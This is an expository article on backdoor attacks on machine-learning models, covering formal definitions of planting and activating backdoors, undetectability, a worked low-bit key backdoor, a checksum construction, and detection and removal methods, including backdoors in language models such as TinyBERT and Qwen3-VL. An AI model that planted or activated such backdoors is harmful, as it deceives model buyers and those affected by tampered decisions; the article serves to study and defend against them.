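# Backdoor Attacks on Machine-Learning Models: The Secret Key, the Input Change That Activates It, and Why a Key Visible in the Model Gives the Attack Away

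## The parts of a backdoor attack

In a backdoor attack on a machine-learning model, an attacker plants hidden behaviour that they can later trigger at will by slightly changing an input. On ordinary inputs, the model works as its buyer expects. The attacker keeps a secret, the backdoor key, which lets anyone who holds it work out which change to make. Backdoors were studied earlier in cryptography, where Young and Yung formalised them in the 1990s. Machine-learning researchers built and searched for backdoors for several years, and called some of them undetectable, before anyone defined the word. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave precise definitions, and later theoretical work builds on them.

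In the opening example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a bank wants a program that takes a loan applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs "approve" or "deny". A program that sorts inputs into categories is called a classifier. Today it would often be a neural network, which passes the input through layers of simple arithmetic units. The connections between units have numerical strengths, called weights. Training runs many past cases through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known answers, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains. The rule for granting loans is therefore stored only in the weights. The bank lacks the computing power and expertise for training, so it hires a supplier, which Goldwasser and colleagues call Snoogle.

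The bank tests the classifier on cases it held back from training and finds it as accurate as Snoogle claimed. Meanwhile, Snoogle sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. For a fee, it tells a customer which few bits of their profile to change so that the bank's classifier approves the loan. These might be the least significant bits of the requested amount, the binary digits that affect its value least. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, with a consultancy whose model predicts the probability of default and whose customers adjust their stated salary or address.

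The bank's test is a sound measure of the model's average behaviour on applicants similar to past ones. Profiles with exactly the right low-order digits almost never turn up in such a sample, so the test doesn't show how the model treats them.

### Measuring a small change

Whether a change is slight depends on how we measure it. A classifier's input x is a list of d numbers, called coordinates, such as income and the requested amount. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes several distances between inputs, two of which matter most here. The L0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ between two inputs. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, regardless of how many coordinates change.

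Suppose an applicant with an income of 52,300.00 asks for 20,000.00. If she writes 52,300.12 and 20,000.37 instead, the L0 distance is 2 and the L∞ distance is 0.37. If she leaves the amount alone and writes an income of 900,000, the L0 distance is only 1, but the L∞ distance is 847,700 and any clerk would notice the change. A small distance on one measure is therefore weak evidence that an edit is hard to notice. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their edits are small on both measures, unlike some earlier attacks that made a very large change to a single coordinate.

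L∞ is meaningful only when the coordinates share a scale. For images, researchers usually let each pixel run from 0 to 1, so changing a pixel from black to white is a change of 1. Text has no low-order digits to adjust, so Kalavasis and colleagues need another way to hide a signal when they extend their attack to language models.

### Backdoor, Activate and the key

The attack consists of two procedures and a key. The first procedure, Backdoor, plants the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues formally define it as a training algorithm that draws labelled examples from a data distribution D (here, applicants with their outcomes) and outputs a tampered classifier h̃ and the backdoor key bk. An honest training algorithm, Train, would output a classifier h and no key. The definition does not specify how the attacker plants the backdoor. A supplier might edit a finished model, corrupt the training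 data, or interfere with the random numbers that training uses.

Activate does the exploiting. It takes an input x and the key, and outputs a new input x′. The difference between x and x′ is the activation perturbation. If −1 stands for "deny" and 1 for "approve", the formal definition requires, for every x in some set S of inputs,

‖x − Activate(x; bk)‖ ≤ γ

h̃(Activate(x; bk)) = −h̃(x)

The upper line requires x′ to lie within distance γ (gamma) of x, using whichever distance measure the planter has chosen. The lower line requires the tampered model to give x′ the opposite answer from x. The backdoor set S contains the inputs on which the attack must succeed, and in an ambitious attack it contains every possible input. Kalavasis and colleagues compare bk to a password, though they call the comparison abstract and not very precise.

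An applicant pays for an approval, though, and this condition only reverses the answer. Run on somebody whom the bank would have approved anyway, Activate produces a denial. Goldwasser and colleagues give a variant for models that output a score between −1 and 1. There, Activate also takes a target ŷ, either −1 or 1, and the score must land within a tolerance β of it:

|h̃(Activate(x, ŷ; bk)) − ŷ| ≤ β

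Snoogle would always set ŷ to 1. For a yes-or-no classifier, the gap between the two versions is small because the planter can store a copy of the model along with the key, as Goldwasser and colleagues remark. Snoogle can run the customer's profile through the copy first and leave the profile unchanged if the answer is already "approve". Kalavasis and colleagues instead require the answer on x′ to differ from the honest model h's answer on x, which is equivalent wherever h and h̃ agree on x.

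The two procedures run at different times and in different places, and this matters to a defender. Backdoor runs once, before delivery, and the bank receives the model that comes out of it. Activate runs afterwards, on the supplier's machines, once for every customer. The bank never has it. What reaches the bank is a stream of applications, a few of which carry odd digits. (Whether a bystander who collects some of those edited applications could learn to make new ones is a separate question, which goes by the name of non-replicability.)

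The definition so far does not require the backdoor to be hidden. Suppose Snoogle's classifier approves every application whose amount ends in 37 cents and otherwise answers exactly as h would. The key is the number 37. Activate overwrites the cents, so γ is less than one dollar, and the change works on every application that the bank would otherwise deny, except those that already end in 37 cents. This satisfies the definition, but it is a poor attack because about one honest applicant in a hundred would trigger it by accident if cents were spread evenly.

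### What "undetectable" means

Undetectability is a further requirement on Backdoor, and it takes the form of a comparison with Train. One can picture it as a game. A referee tosses a coin. On heads the referee runs Train, and on tails Backdoor, keeping the key back. The referee then passes the resulting model to a distinguisher, which is any algorithm that tries to tell the two sources apart, and the distinguisher outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest". Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 in the two cases:

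advantage = |Pr[output 1, given h̃] − Pr[output 1, given h]|

Advantage ranges from 0 for blind guessing to 1 for perfect detection. A distinguisher with advantage a can win the game with probability (1 + a)/2, so one with an advantage of 0.02 is right 51 times in 100.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which the planter sets, such as the length of the key. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. "Negligible" means that, as n grows, the advantage eventually drops below one over any polynomial in n. Kalavasis and colleagues give 1/2ⁿ as a quantity that qualifies and 1/n¹⁰ as one that does not. The condition covers every efficient algorithm, including those written by people who know exactly how Train and Backdoor work.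 Only the planter's random choices in this particular run, including the key, remain secret.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the referee gives the distinguisher. With black-box access, the distinguisher can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. With white-box access, it gets the model's complete description, including its code, architecture and weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) also includes the training data. A white-box distinguisher can run the model itself and make any query a black-box distinguisher could, so white-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability. The converse is false, because a model may answer normally on every input that anyone without the key thinks to try while a line in its code reveals the backdoor.

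The 37-cent backdoor can be detected even with only black-box access. A distinguisher takes an application that any reasonable classifier would deny and submits it a hundred times, once with each possible cents ending. A classifier without a backdoor would be very unlikely to approve the application at 37 cents and deny it at the other ninety-nine endings, and the same result for a second and third applicant would confirm the backdoor.

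The bank in the loan story only compares the model's answers with known outcomes and takes an average. Goldwasser and colleagues also define undetectability for this case. Under their definition, called statistic-access undetectability, any such average may differ between honest and backdoored models by at most a small ε. They include this definition for completeness and build their attacks to meet the stricter standards.

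The terms "white-box" and "black-box" can mislead readers who know them from computer security. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses them in its taxonomy of attacks to describe how much the attacker knows about the system. In the literature on undetectable backdoors, they describe how much the person looking for the backdoor knows. The planter trained the model and knows everything about it in either case. A "black-box undetectable" backdoor is one that testing does not reveal, though inspection might.

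The game is also limited by its need for an honest source of models on the heads side. If a network's weights come from a known random distribution, that distribution defines precisely what an honest model looks like. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) observes that pre-trained models, which many organisations download and adapt, lack this baseline because their weights are fixed and nobody can write down the distribution they came from. "Undetectable" always means undetectable relative to some Train, and for a downloaded model it can be unclear what Train should be.

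A model with an undetectable backdoor must be about as accurate on ordinary data as an honest one, because a distinguisher can measure accuracy. This explains the bank's good test result. Suppose Train produced classifiers that were right 95% of the time and Backdoor produced classifiers that were right 85% of the time. A distinguisher could run the model on 1,000 labelled cases and output "backdoored" whenever the score fell below 90%. Chance variation on 1,000 cases is about one percentage point, so the distinguisher would win nearly every round. This test needs only queries and labelled data, so under either kind of access an undetectable backdoor can leave no such gap, and the inputs on which the tampered model misbehaves must make up a vanishing share of the data, as Goldwasser and colleagues note. Undetectability guarantees only that the two kinds of model are about equally accurate,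 so if Train gives poor models, Backdoor may give equally poor ones.

Passing the accuracy test therefore gives the bank no evidence against a backdoor of this kind, because every model with such a backdoor passes it by design.

The definition protects only against efficient distinguishers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes that restriction for a class of networks. The honest and tampered models, including their weights, come from distributions so close that no algorithm, however long it runs, can tell them apart with an advantage above some ε. If the honest model classifies cats and dogs with 99% accuracy, the tampered one therefore has an accuracy of at least 99% − ε. However, ε is small but not negligible in the technical sense, and the paper gives an efficient test whose advantage comes close to it. Neither this guarantee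 nor the one in the game above is strictly stronger, because this one covers more distinguishers but allows each a larger advantage.

### Adversarial examples need no key

Small edits can also fool classifiers in which nobody has planted a backdoor. An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from a correctly classified one but gets a wrong answer. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports on a standard image network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 8/255 of its range, a change people generally cannot see. More than a decade of research has not solved the problem.

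Anyone can look for adversarial examples. An attacker with white-box access treats the search as an optimisation problem and follows the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each input coordinate. With black-box access, NIST reports, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST also describes universal perturbations, single small changes that cause errors on most images and carry over from one network to another.

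This casts doubt on the loan story, because if the bank's classifier probably has such weak points already, Snoogle hardly needs to plant one. Goldwasser and colleagues respond by pointing to several differences between existing weak points and planted ones. These are best considered separately because some are stronger than others.

The most important consequence of undetectable backdoors concerns models without adversarial examples. If a training method guaranteed perfectly robust classifiers, and someone could plant a backdoor that was undetectable relative to that method, the tampered model would misclassify some input near every input, yet no efficient algorithm could tell it from a robust one. Progress on adversarial examples would therefore not solve the backdoor problem, and an auditor trying to certify a model as robust by examining it would face the same obstacle as one looking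 for backdoors.

Checking the training process may not reveal a backdoor. Even if the bank could verify that Snoogle ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, Snoogle might have tampered with the random numbers the algorithm used. NIST also lists control over source code, including the random number generator, as a way for attackers to get in, and notes that it can let them insert backdoors when a buyer outsources training.

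Goldwasser and colleagues also compare the sizes of the edits. For any non-trivial classifier in d dimensions, geometry alone guarantees that a typical input lies within a distance of the order of √d of a point classified differently. Their backdoors need a change of only about d^ε, for some small ε. With a million coordinates, √d is 1,000, while d^0.1 is about 4. But √d is the distance at which adversarial examples become unavoidable, and real networks often fail at much smaller distances. The images in the example from Salvatore and colleagues have 3,072 coordinates, so √d is about 55, while a change of 8/255 in every coordinate has a Euclidean length of only about 1.7. For an ordinary network, the backdoor's size advantage may be slight or absent.

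The last part is the key. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that anyone can exploit natural adversarial examples, whereas activating a backdoor takes a secret that only the planter and friends possess. This describes the mechanism correctly, but Bogdanov and colleagues object that the 2022 work never examined whether the secret gives its holder more power than everyone else. They studied the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues built to survive white-box inspection in a simple network with one hidden layer, and report that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

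Their own definition compares what someone can do with the key to what anyone can do without it. It covers the reverse of the loan trick, in which the key changes the input but the model's output barely moves. For any starting input, the key must produce a different input whose output is within a distance δ₀ of the original output. Without the key, no efficient algorithm, even one given all the model's weights, may find any pair of distinct inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other. The ratio δ₁/δ₀ is the strength of the backdoor. The definition counts a backdoor as meaningful only if this ratio exceeds 1, which rules out keys that do no better than what anyone with the model could efficiently compute.

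In the loan story, Snoogle still has a modest practical advantage over an outsider. An outsider who attacks the bank by trial and error must submit hundreds of near-identical applications, which the bank may well notice. Snoogle doesn't need to submit any, because Activate works from the key. An outsider could avoid the repeated applications by training a substitute model and hoping that its weak points carry over to the bank's model. This often works, but it is not guaranteed for any particular applicant.

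The overlap also causes trouble for a defender who looks for backdoors by running an ordinary adversarial search on the delivered model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) examines such searches on models with known backdoors and reports that a search aimed at the planter's chosen answer may reach it through the planted behaviour or through an unrelated weakness. The successful edit alone does not show which. If the model labels an edited picture of a cat "dog", the edit may have activated a backdoor, or it may have exploited what the model learned about dogs. A search that finds no such edits is also inconclusive, because the model may still have a backdoor that the method cannot reach.

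## A simple backdoor with the key in the least significant bits

The 37-cent backdoor fails because a tester can try all hundred endings. An attacker can avoid this by using a key too long to guess, but the key has to fit into an input without changing any coordinate much. The least significant bits of an image have room for such a key.

### Numbers as bits

A computer stores a whole number as a row of binary digits, or bits, each worth twice as much as the one to its right. In an 8-bit number, the leftmost bit is worth 128 and the rightmost, the least significant, is worth 1. The number 150 is 10010110 in binary, or 128 + 16 + 4 + 2. Flipping its leftmost bit gives 22, while flipping its rightmost bit gives 151. Greyscale images usually store each pixel's brightness as an 8-bit number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so flipping the least significant bit changes the brightness by 1/255 of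 the full range.

*Securing LSB embedding against structural steganalysis* (Powell, 2020) describes hiding a message in the least significant bits of an image as the oldest technique of steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. If a pixel's lowest bit already equals the message bit, the sender leaves the pixel alone. Otherwise the sender adds 1 to an even value or subtracts 1 from an odd one, which never takes a pixel outside the range 0 to 255. The recipient reads the message off the low bits. People are very unlikely to see the changes, according to Powell, but a program that counts pixel values may detect them.

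The same trick works for fractions. Kalavasis and colleagues treat each coordinate as a number between 0 and 1, written as k bits after the binary point. If the attacker keeps the first k′ bits and overwrites the rest, the coordinate changes by less than 1/2^k′. Keeping ten bits, for example, limits the change to less than 1/1024. An input with d coordinates has room for d(k − k′) hidden bits, so storing inputs at higher precision lets the attacker hide more bits without raising the limit on how much each coordinate changes.

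### The tampered model and its Activate

Kalavasis and colleagues describe the simplest backdoor of this kind in order to reject it. The planter trains an honest model h in the usual way, picks a random string of bits as the key bk, and delivers this model:

h̃(x) = y, if the low bits of x contain bk and an encoding of the answer y

h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise

Activate overwrites the low bits of x at the agreed positions with bk and the answer y that the customer wants. It works on every input and doesn't need to search or run the model. Since the input contains the answer, one key can produce any output. The planter doesn't have to change the training data or the weights of h, because the check is separate from h and overrides its output.

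Kalavasis and colleagues reject this design because anyone who reads the model's code finds the check and the key, and can then activate the backdoor on any input. Finding them is much harder for someone who can only query the model.

### A worked example

A classifier of handwritten digits might take 28 by 28 greyscale images with 8-bit pixels, so each image has 784 lowest bits, one per pixel. The planter picks a random 128-bit key and assigns each key bit to its own pixel. The answer the model should give is one of ten digits, which takes another 4 bits. The key and answer together use the lowest bits of 132 pixels, and the other 652 pixels stay unchanged.

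Suppose a customer has an image of a 3 and wants the model to answer "8". Activate writes 1000, which is 8 in binary, into the least significant bits of the four answer pixels, and writes the key into those of the 128 key pixels. A key pixel with the value 150 stays at 150 if its key bit is 0 and becomes 151 if its key bit is 1. A random key bit matches the pixel's existing bit half the time, so Activate changes about 66 pixels on average and never more than 132. This count is the L0 distance between the two images. The L∞ distance is 1/255, an eighth of the change that is enough to defeat the ordinary image network in the example from Salvatore and colleagues.

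If a tester doesn't know the key, any image they submit matches bk in its 128 key positions with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, because there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible patterns. At a million queries per second, a trillion queries would take eleven and a half days, and the chance that at least one matches is at most 10¹² × 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

This probability comes from choosing the key by coin tosses, so it holds for every image, even though real images are far from random. The background of a scanned digit, for example, is often pure black, so its low bits are all 0. If the planter chose an all-zero key and put it in the margins, ordinary pictures would activate the backdoor, and an accuracy test would expose it.

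The black margins also make activated images easier to spot. A pixel of value 1 among zeros looks black to a person, but a program that lists pixel values would reveal it. Photographs are noisier, so detecting a message in them takes statistics. As Powell explains, writing random bits into an image evens out the numbers of pixels with values 2k and 2k + 1, and the most sensitive methods can detect messages that occupy as little as 3% of the available space. The key and answer in this example occupy 17%. However, undetectability concerns the model, and these methods examine its inputs. A buyer who tests the classifier before any customer has used the backdoor has no activated image to examine.

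Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a backdoor of this kind in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. Their check looks in the low bits for a short message with a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret can produce, instead of a fixed key. They attached it to ResNet-18, a standard image network, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The clean network classified 92.26% of the test images correctly. The tampered network scored 92.29% when the signed message was in the wrong pixels and 0.80% when it was in the right ones. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the corresponding figures were 80.11%, 80.11% and 1.03%. Misplacing one pixel was enough to stop the backdoor from activating. The results also illustrate how little an honest classifier depends on the low bits, since writing hundreds of them in the wrong place left its accuracy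 almost unchanged.

### Inputs with too little room

A long key needs a long input. Ngo and colleagues could not fit a type of signature about 19,000 bits long into a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values. The loan application is far shorter. Suppose Snoogle uses the seven lowest bits of the income and of the requested amount, both in cents. This changes each number by at most 1.27, but it leaves only 14 bits for the key and the answer together. A tester could submit the same application with all 16,384 combinations and find any backdoor that worked this way. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that inputs are longer than the security parameter. The profile-cleaning service would need an application form with many more numerical fields, or with scanned documents attached.

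Text is a harder case because it has no low bits that can be changed without visibly changing the input. Computers store letters as numbers, but neighbouring numbers don't stand for similar letters. In the ASCII code, "cat" is 99, 97, 116, and flipping the lowest bit of each number gives 98, 96, 117, which is a "b", a backtick and a "u". Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a numbered vocabulary. Changing a token's number even by one replaces it with a different token, which may be unrelated.

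Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that the planter has some other way of hiding bits in text. Formally, this is a pair of functions, one that takes a prompt and a secret bit string and returns an altered prompt, and another that recovers the string from the altered prompt. They don't construct such a pair, but they sketch one based on typos. Each word in an agreed list has a common misspelling, with the correct spelling standing for 0 and the misspelling for 1. A random 128-bit key would then need 128 such words, about 64 of them misspelt, which is a lot for one prompt.

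Van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, put a cruder backdoor in TinyBERT, a small language model that here scored whether two sentences had the same meaning. Activate adds 256 characters to the end of the input to encode a 1,024-bit signature. The unmodified TinyBERT handles every input without a valid signature, so accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same. A random ending would be valid with probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, so a tester who can only query the model has almost no chance of finding the backdoor. But anyone who reads an activated prompt will see 256 characters of gibberish at the end.

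### The checksum backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues had already published a similar warm-up construction that uses the signs of the coordinates instead of their low bits. They start from any neural network N with d input coordinates and choose a number n, much smaller than d, as the length of the key. The planter divides the coordinates into n groups I₁, …, Iₙ of nearly equal size and draws a secret vector v of n random bits. Let sgn(z) be 1 if z is zero or positive, and 0 if z is negative. The parity of a group is 1 if an odd number of its coordinates have sign 1, and 0 otherwise. The check is a checksum, a condition on a summary of the input:

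c(x) = 1 if, for every i from 1 to n, the parity of group Iᵢ equals vᵢ

c(x) = 0 otherwise

The planter also picks one coordinate of the input, x_out. The tampered network N′ outputs N(x) when c(x) = 0 and the sign of x_out when c(x) = 1. Two short lemmas show that this works.

By Lemma 5.1, for any input x, c(x) = 1 with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the random choice of v. The proof starts from a fixed x, which also fixes the parity of every group. Each vᵢ is an independent random bit, so it equals the parity of its group with probability 1/2, and all n agree with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

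Lemma 5.2 states that changing at most n coordinates, without increasing the magnitude of any, turns any input x into an input x′ with c(x′) = 1. The proof goes through the groups one at a time. A group whose parity is already right stays the same. In any other group, flipping the sign of any one coordinate corrects the parity. For example, a group with the values 0.4, −1.2 and 0.7 has two coordinates with sign 1, so its parity is 0. If vᵢ is 1, this parity is wrong, and replacing 0.4 with −0.4 corrects it by leaving only one coordinate with sign 1.

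Activate first gives x_out the sign for the desired answer, then repairs the groups by changing other coordinates. It changes at most n + 1 coordinates, the bound in Theorem 5.3 of Goldwasser and colleagues. About half the groups need no repair, just as about half the low bits already match in the image example.

Overwriting a coordinate's low bits limits how far it can move, whereas flipping its sign moves it by twice its magnitude, so replacing 0.9 with −0.9 is a change of 1.8. Goldwasser and colleagues call these changes small, assuming the inputs lie in a bounded range. Activate can make smaller changes by flipping the coordinate nearest zero in each group, since the proof allows any coordinate in the group to be flipped. If a million coordinates were spread evenly between −1 and 1 and n were 128, each group would have about 7,800 members. The one nearest zero would typically be about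 0.00013 away from it, so the flip would move it by about 0.00026.

The digit images don't leave that much choice. Pixel values from 0 to 255 are never negative, so the planter would first have to subtract the midpoint, 127.5, to get both signs. With 128 groups, each has only about six pixels. In the margins all six may be black, and flipping the sign of a black pixel makes it white. Dozens of white specks on a black border would be hard to miss. (An input of exactly zero causes a different problem, because changing its sign has no effect, so every group needs at least one coordinate that isn't zero.)

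### Why accuracy tests and queries find neither

Each input in an accuracy test has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of setting off either backdoor, over the planter's random choice of key, with n = 128 in the image example. Averaged over all possible keys, the share of ordinary inputs that set off the backdoor is therefore also 2⁻¹²⁸. The share may be larger for some keys, but the probability that it exceeds 2⁻⁶⁴ is at most 2⁻⁶⁴, because otherwise the average would exceed 2⁻¹²⁸. So except with negligible probability, h̃ and h have the same accuracy to about nineteen decimal places.

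A larger test set helps very little. A tester who runs a million cases and sees no misbehaviour can conclude with 95% confidence that misbehaviour affects fewer than about three inputs per million. Ruling out a rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ with the same confidence would take about 10³⁹ cases.

Instead of sampling, the tester could use earlier answers to choose each query. A search for ordinary adversarial examples does this by keeping the small edits that push the model's output the right way. Neither check guides such a search, because an image with 127 of the 128 key bits correct gets the same output as it would from h, and so does one with none correct. Until a query succeeds, the tester learns from each answer only that one more pattern is not the key. The remaining patterns stay equally likely, so the chance of success within q queries is at most q/2ⁿ, however the tester chooses them. This bound doesn't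 depend on the tester's computing power, so both simple backdoors resist queries without any cryptographic assumption.

The argument assumes that the tester sees only outputs, but running time can reveal more. Ngo and colleagues found that extracting and checking their longest signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18 on an unmodified image. Since their procedure does this work on every input, a buyer who timed the model against a comparable clean network would notice the delay. Comparing 128 bits takes almost no time, though, and van Harskamp measured no slowdown from the signature check on TinyBERT.

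The tester must also have no activated inputs, because someone with a single activated digit image could copy all 784 of its low bits onto another image and get the same planted answer, without knowing which bits mattered. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an outsider who has collected enough activated examples can also use the checksum backdoor.

Above all, the tester must not be able to read the model. The bounds 2⁻¹²⁸ and q/2ⁿ hold only for a tester who considers every key equally likely. But h̃ must contain bk to compare it with an input's low bits, and N′ likewise contains v. A tester with white-box access can copy the key from the model, write it into an image and activate the backdoor with the first query.

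## What an inspector finds when the key is written in the model

The low-bit backdoor works by comparing an input with the key bk, so the planter has to deliver bk along with the model. Kalavasis and colleagues see two problems with this. The code shows that the model has a backdoor, and it reveals the key. A planter can fix one problem without fixing the other.

The code shows the backdoor because the check is an extra branch. An untampered digit classifier sends all 784 pixels through the same layers. The tampered one also has a branch that takes only the lowest bits of 132 pixels and can override the network's answer based on them. Reading digits doesn't require this, and ordinary training adjusts weights without adding new paths to a network. An inspector who notices the branch can conclude that somebody put it there, even without knowing which inputs activate it.

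The constant inside the branch does more harm because it is the key, and anyone who reads it can do everything the planter can. A clerk with access to the file, a contractor, or a thief who copies it could write the key into any image and make the model give any answer they choose. The planter hoped to sell this power but has given it to everyone who receives the model. This is worse for the buyer than a backdoor whose key only the supplier holds.

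Storing a scrambled version of the key would remove the constant but leave the branch visible. The signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed is also visible, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as explicit in the model's weights and easy to discover by white-box inspection.

### Reading the key off the weights

In source code, the key appears as a 128-bit constant (32 hexadecimal characters) near a list of pixel positions. An attacker who delivers only weights can build the check for the key out of the network's units, but an inspector can still read the key there.

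For example, the key could be the four bits 1011. A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the weights are +1, −1, +1, +1 and the threshold is 2.5, the unit fires when b₁ − b₂ + b₃ + b₄ exceeds 2.5, where b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ are the input bits.

| Input bits | Sum | Does the unit fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 1 − 0 + 1 + 1 = 3 | yes |
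| 1111 | 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2 | no |
| 1010 | 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 | no |
| 0100 | 0 − 1 + 0 + 0 = −1 | no |

The unit fires on 1011 and on none of the other fifteen patterns. An inspector can read this key from the signs of the weights by writing 1 for each positive weight and 0 for each negative one. The inspector can then check the result against the threshold, which is always 0.5 less than the number of ones in the key. A random 128-bit key has about 64 ones, so its threshold would be around 63.5.

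The planter cannot hide the key by choosing different weights for a single unit. Suppose the unit fires on the key k and on no other pattern. Then flipping any one bit of k must lower the sum, since otherwise the unit would fire on the flipped pattern too. If bit kᵢ is 1, flipping it removes wᵢ from the sum, so wᵢ must be positive. If kᵢ is 0, flipping it adds wᵢ, so wᵢ must be negative. The signs of the weights therefore reveal the key, and rescaling the weights does not change their signs.

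An inspector who can run the model and watch its internal values can find the key without reading the signs. In the example, the sum equals the number of ones in the key minus the number of wrong bits in the input. The inspector starts from any image and flips the lowest bit of one key pixel at a time. The sum rises by 1 if the flip corrected the bit and falls by 1 if it made the bit wrong. After 129 runs, the inspector knows all 128 bits. A tester with black-box access can't use this method because they can't see the sum.

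The network also has to extract the low bits before it can compare them, and this leaves more traces. A pixel usually enters the network as one number, such as 150/255. To turn 150 into 0 and 151 into 1, some part of the network must change its output from 0 to 1 over an input step of only 1/255, which takes very large weights or several successive layers. A clean image classifier has little need for such a steep change, because its outputs hardly depend on the low bits.

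An attacker can make the key harder to read by splitting the comparison between input and key among many units, or by mixing that comparison into the honest network's arithmetic. Obfuscation is the extreme form of this, and aims to make the workings of the whole program unreadable.

### What one activated input gives away

Using the key also exposes it, even if nobody inspects the model. Someone who has one activated image can reuse its low bits on any other image, and with black-box access to the model they can also recover the key.

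Suppose an inspector has an image of a 3 that the model labels "8". They flip the lowest bit of one pixel, submit the image, note the answer and flip the bit back, then repeat this for every other pixel. If the pixel belongs to the key, the check fails and the model answers "3". If it is one of the four answer pixels, the check still passes, but the model no longer answers "8" because the pattern that sets the digit has changed. For any of the other 652 pixels, the answer stays "8". After 784 queries, the inspector knows which pixels matter and what their low bits must be. A few more queries show which pattern in the answer pixels produces which digit.

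Every customer holds an activated input, so the planter's first customer may be able to activate other inputs and become a competitor. Non-replicability, as Kalavasis and colleagues define it, rules this out by requiring that nobody be able to produce a new activated input after seeing a list of inputs with their activated versions. The fixed key fails this requirement even when the list has only one entry.

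Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, show how a defender could exploit this leak. They planted a check for the word "image" in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, so that it refused to answer questions containing the word. They then trained an anomaly detector on how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer, using only harmless prompts. The detector flagged all 500 prompts that contained the trigger and 2.6% of those that didn't.

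For each flagged prompt, Briglia and colleagues identified the word that contributed most to the alarm. In 499 of the 500 cases it was the trigger word, and deleting the top-ranked word stopped the alarm in 491. A defender who had never read the model's code could have learned the trigger from a single flagged prompt. The detector was weaker on BLIP, a model that matches captions to pictures, where it caught 1,386 of 1,500 activated inputs and raised false alarms on about 10% of clean ones. A one-word trigger is also much easier to identify than a key spread over 128 pixels, although the pixel-by-pixel test above would also work on such a key.

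### The distinguisher and its advantage

These observations are enough for a distinguisher to win the game that defines undetectability. The referee gives it a model with its complete description, and it searches for a part that compares low bits of the input with a constant. If it finds none, it outputs 0. If it finds a candidate, it takes twenty ordinary images, picks a random digit for each, writes the candidate key and the digit into the low bits, and runs the model. It outputs 1 only if the model returns the chosen digit all twenty times.

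The tampered model always passes this test. An honest model has no reason to obey. If it ignores the low bits, as honest classifiers nearly do, it agrees with a randomly chosen digit one time in ten and with twenty in a row with probability 10⁻²⁰. Even if the search threw up a million false candidates, the chance that any of them passed would be at most 10⁻¹⁴. So if q is the probability that the distinguisher overlooks the check in a tampered model, its advantage is

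advantage ≈ 1 − q

In the formal game, q is essentially zero, because whoever writes the distinguisher is allowed to know where in the model Backdoor puts the check. The advantage is therefore close to 1, and the backdoor is not white-box undetectable. The checksum backdoor is not white-box undetectable either, because a reader can copy the secret vector v and the grouping of the coordinates from the network. Both backdoors are undetectable with black-box access but easy to detect with white-box access.

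But a real inspector doesn't know which construction the planter used, or even whether there is a planter. The value of q could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### What a defender does with the key

The defender's first job is to confirm the finding, using the same test as the distinguisher. If the key is real, writing it into clean images should make the model return whatever digits the defender chooses, and writing it with one bit wrong should leave the model behaving normally. This test separates a real key from the many harmless constants in any large program, and it will convince people who can't read the code.

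The defender can then remove the check. Because it is separate from the honest model h and only overrides h's output, disconnecting it leaves exactly h. The defender can verify that ordinary images get the same answers as before and that the key no longer works. Retraining is a poor substitute when the check is part of the network's architecture (its layout of operations, as opposed to its weights), because the check may contain nothing for training to adjust. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of such backdoors, notes that they survive even if the buyer resets every weight and retrains on clean data.

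Such a clean removal is not always possible. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a multi-year US intelligence programme that studied backdoors hidden in the values of weights, and calls their complete removal an unsolved problem. Removal attempts are scored by multiplying the share of the trigger's success that a treatment eliminates by the share of the model's general ability that it preserves, so a perfect treatment scores 1. On a language-model leaderboard reproduced in the report, the best entry scored 0.52. Even when the backdoor is a separable branch, removing one check does not show that there isn't another, so a buyer who has found one has good reason to discard the model.

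If the bank has kept its inputs, it can also search them for the key to find past uses of the backdoor. Even among a billion stored images, the chance of an accidental match is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, so every match is an activated input. The answer bits next to the key show which answer the customer ordered. The bank can then review the decisions it made on those inputs.

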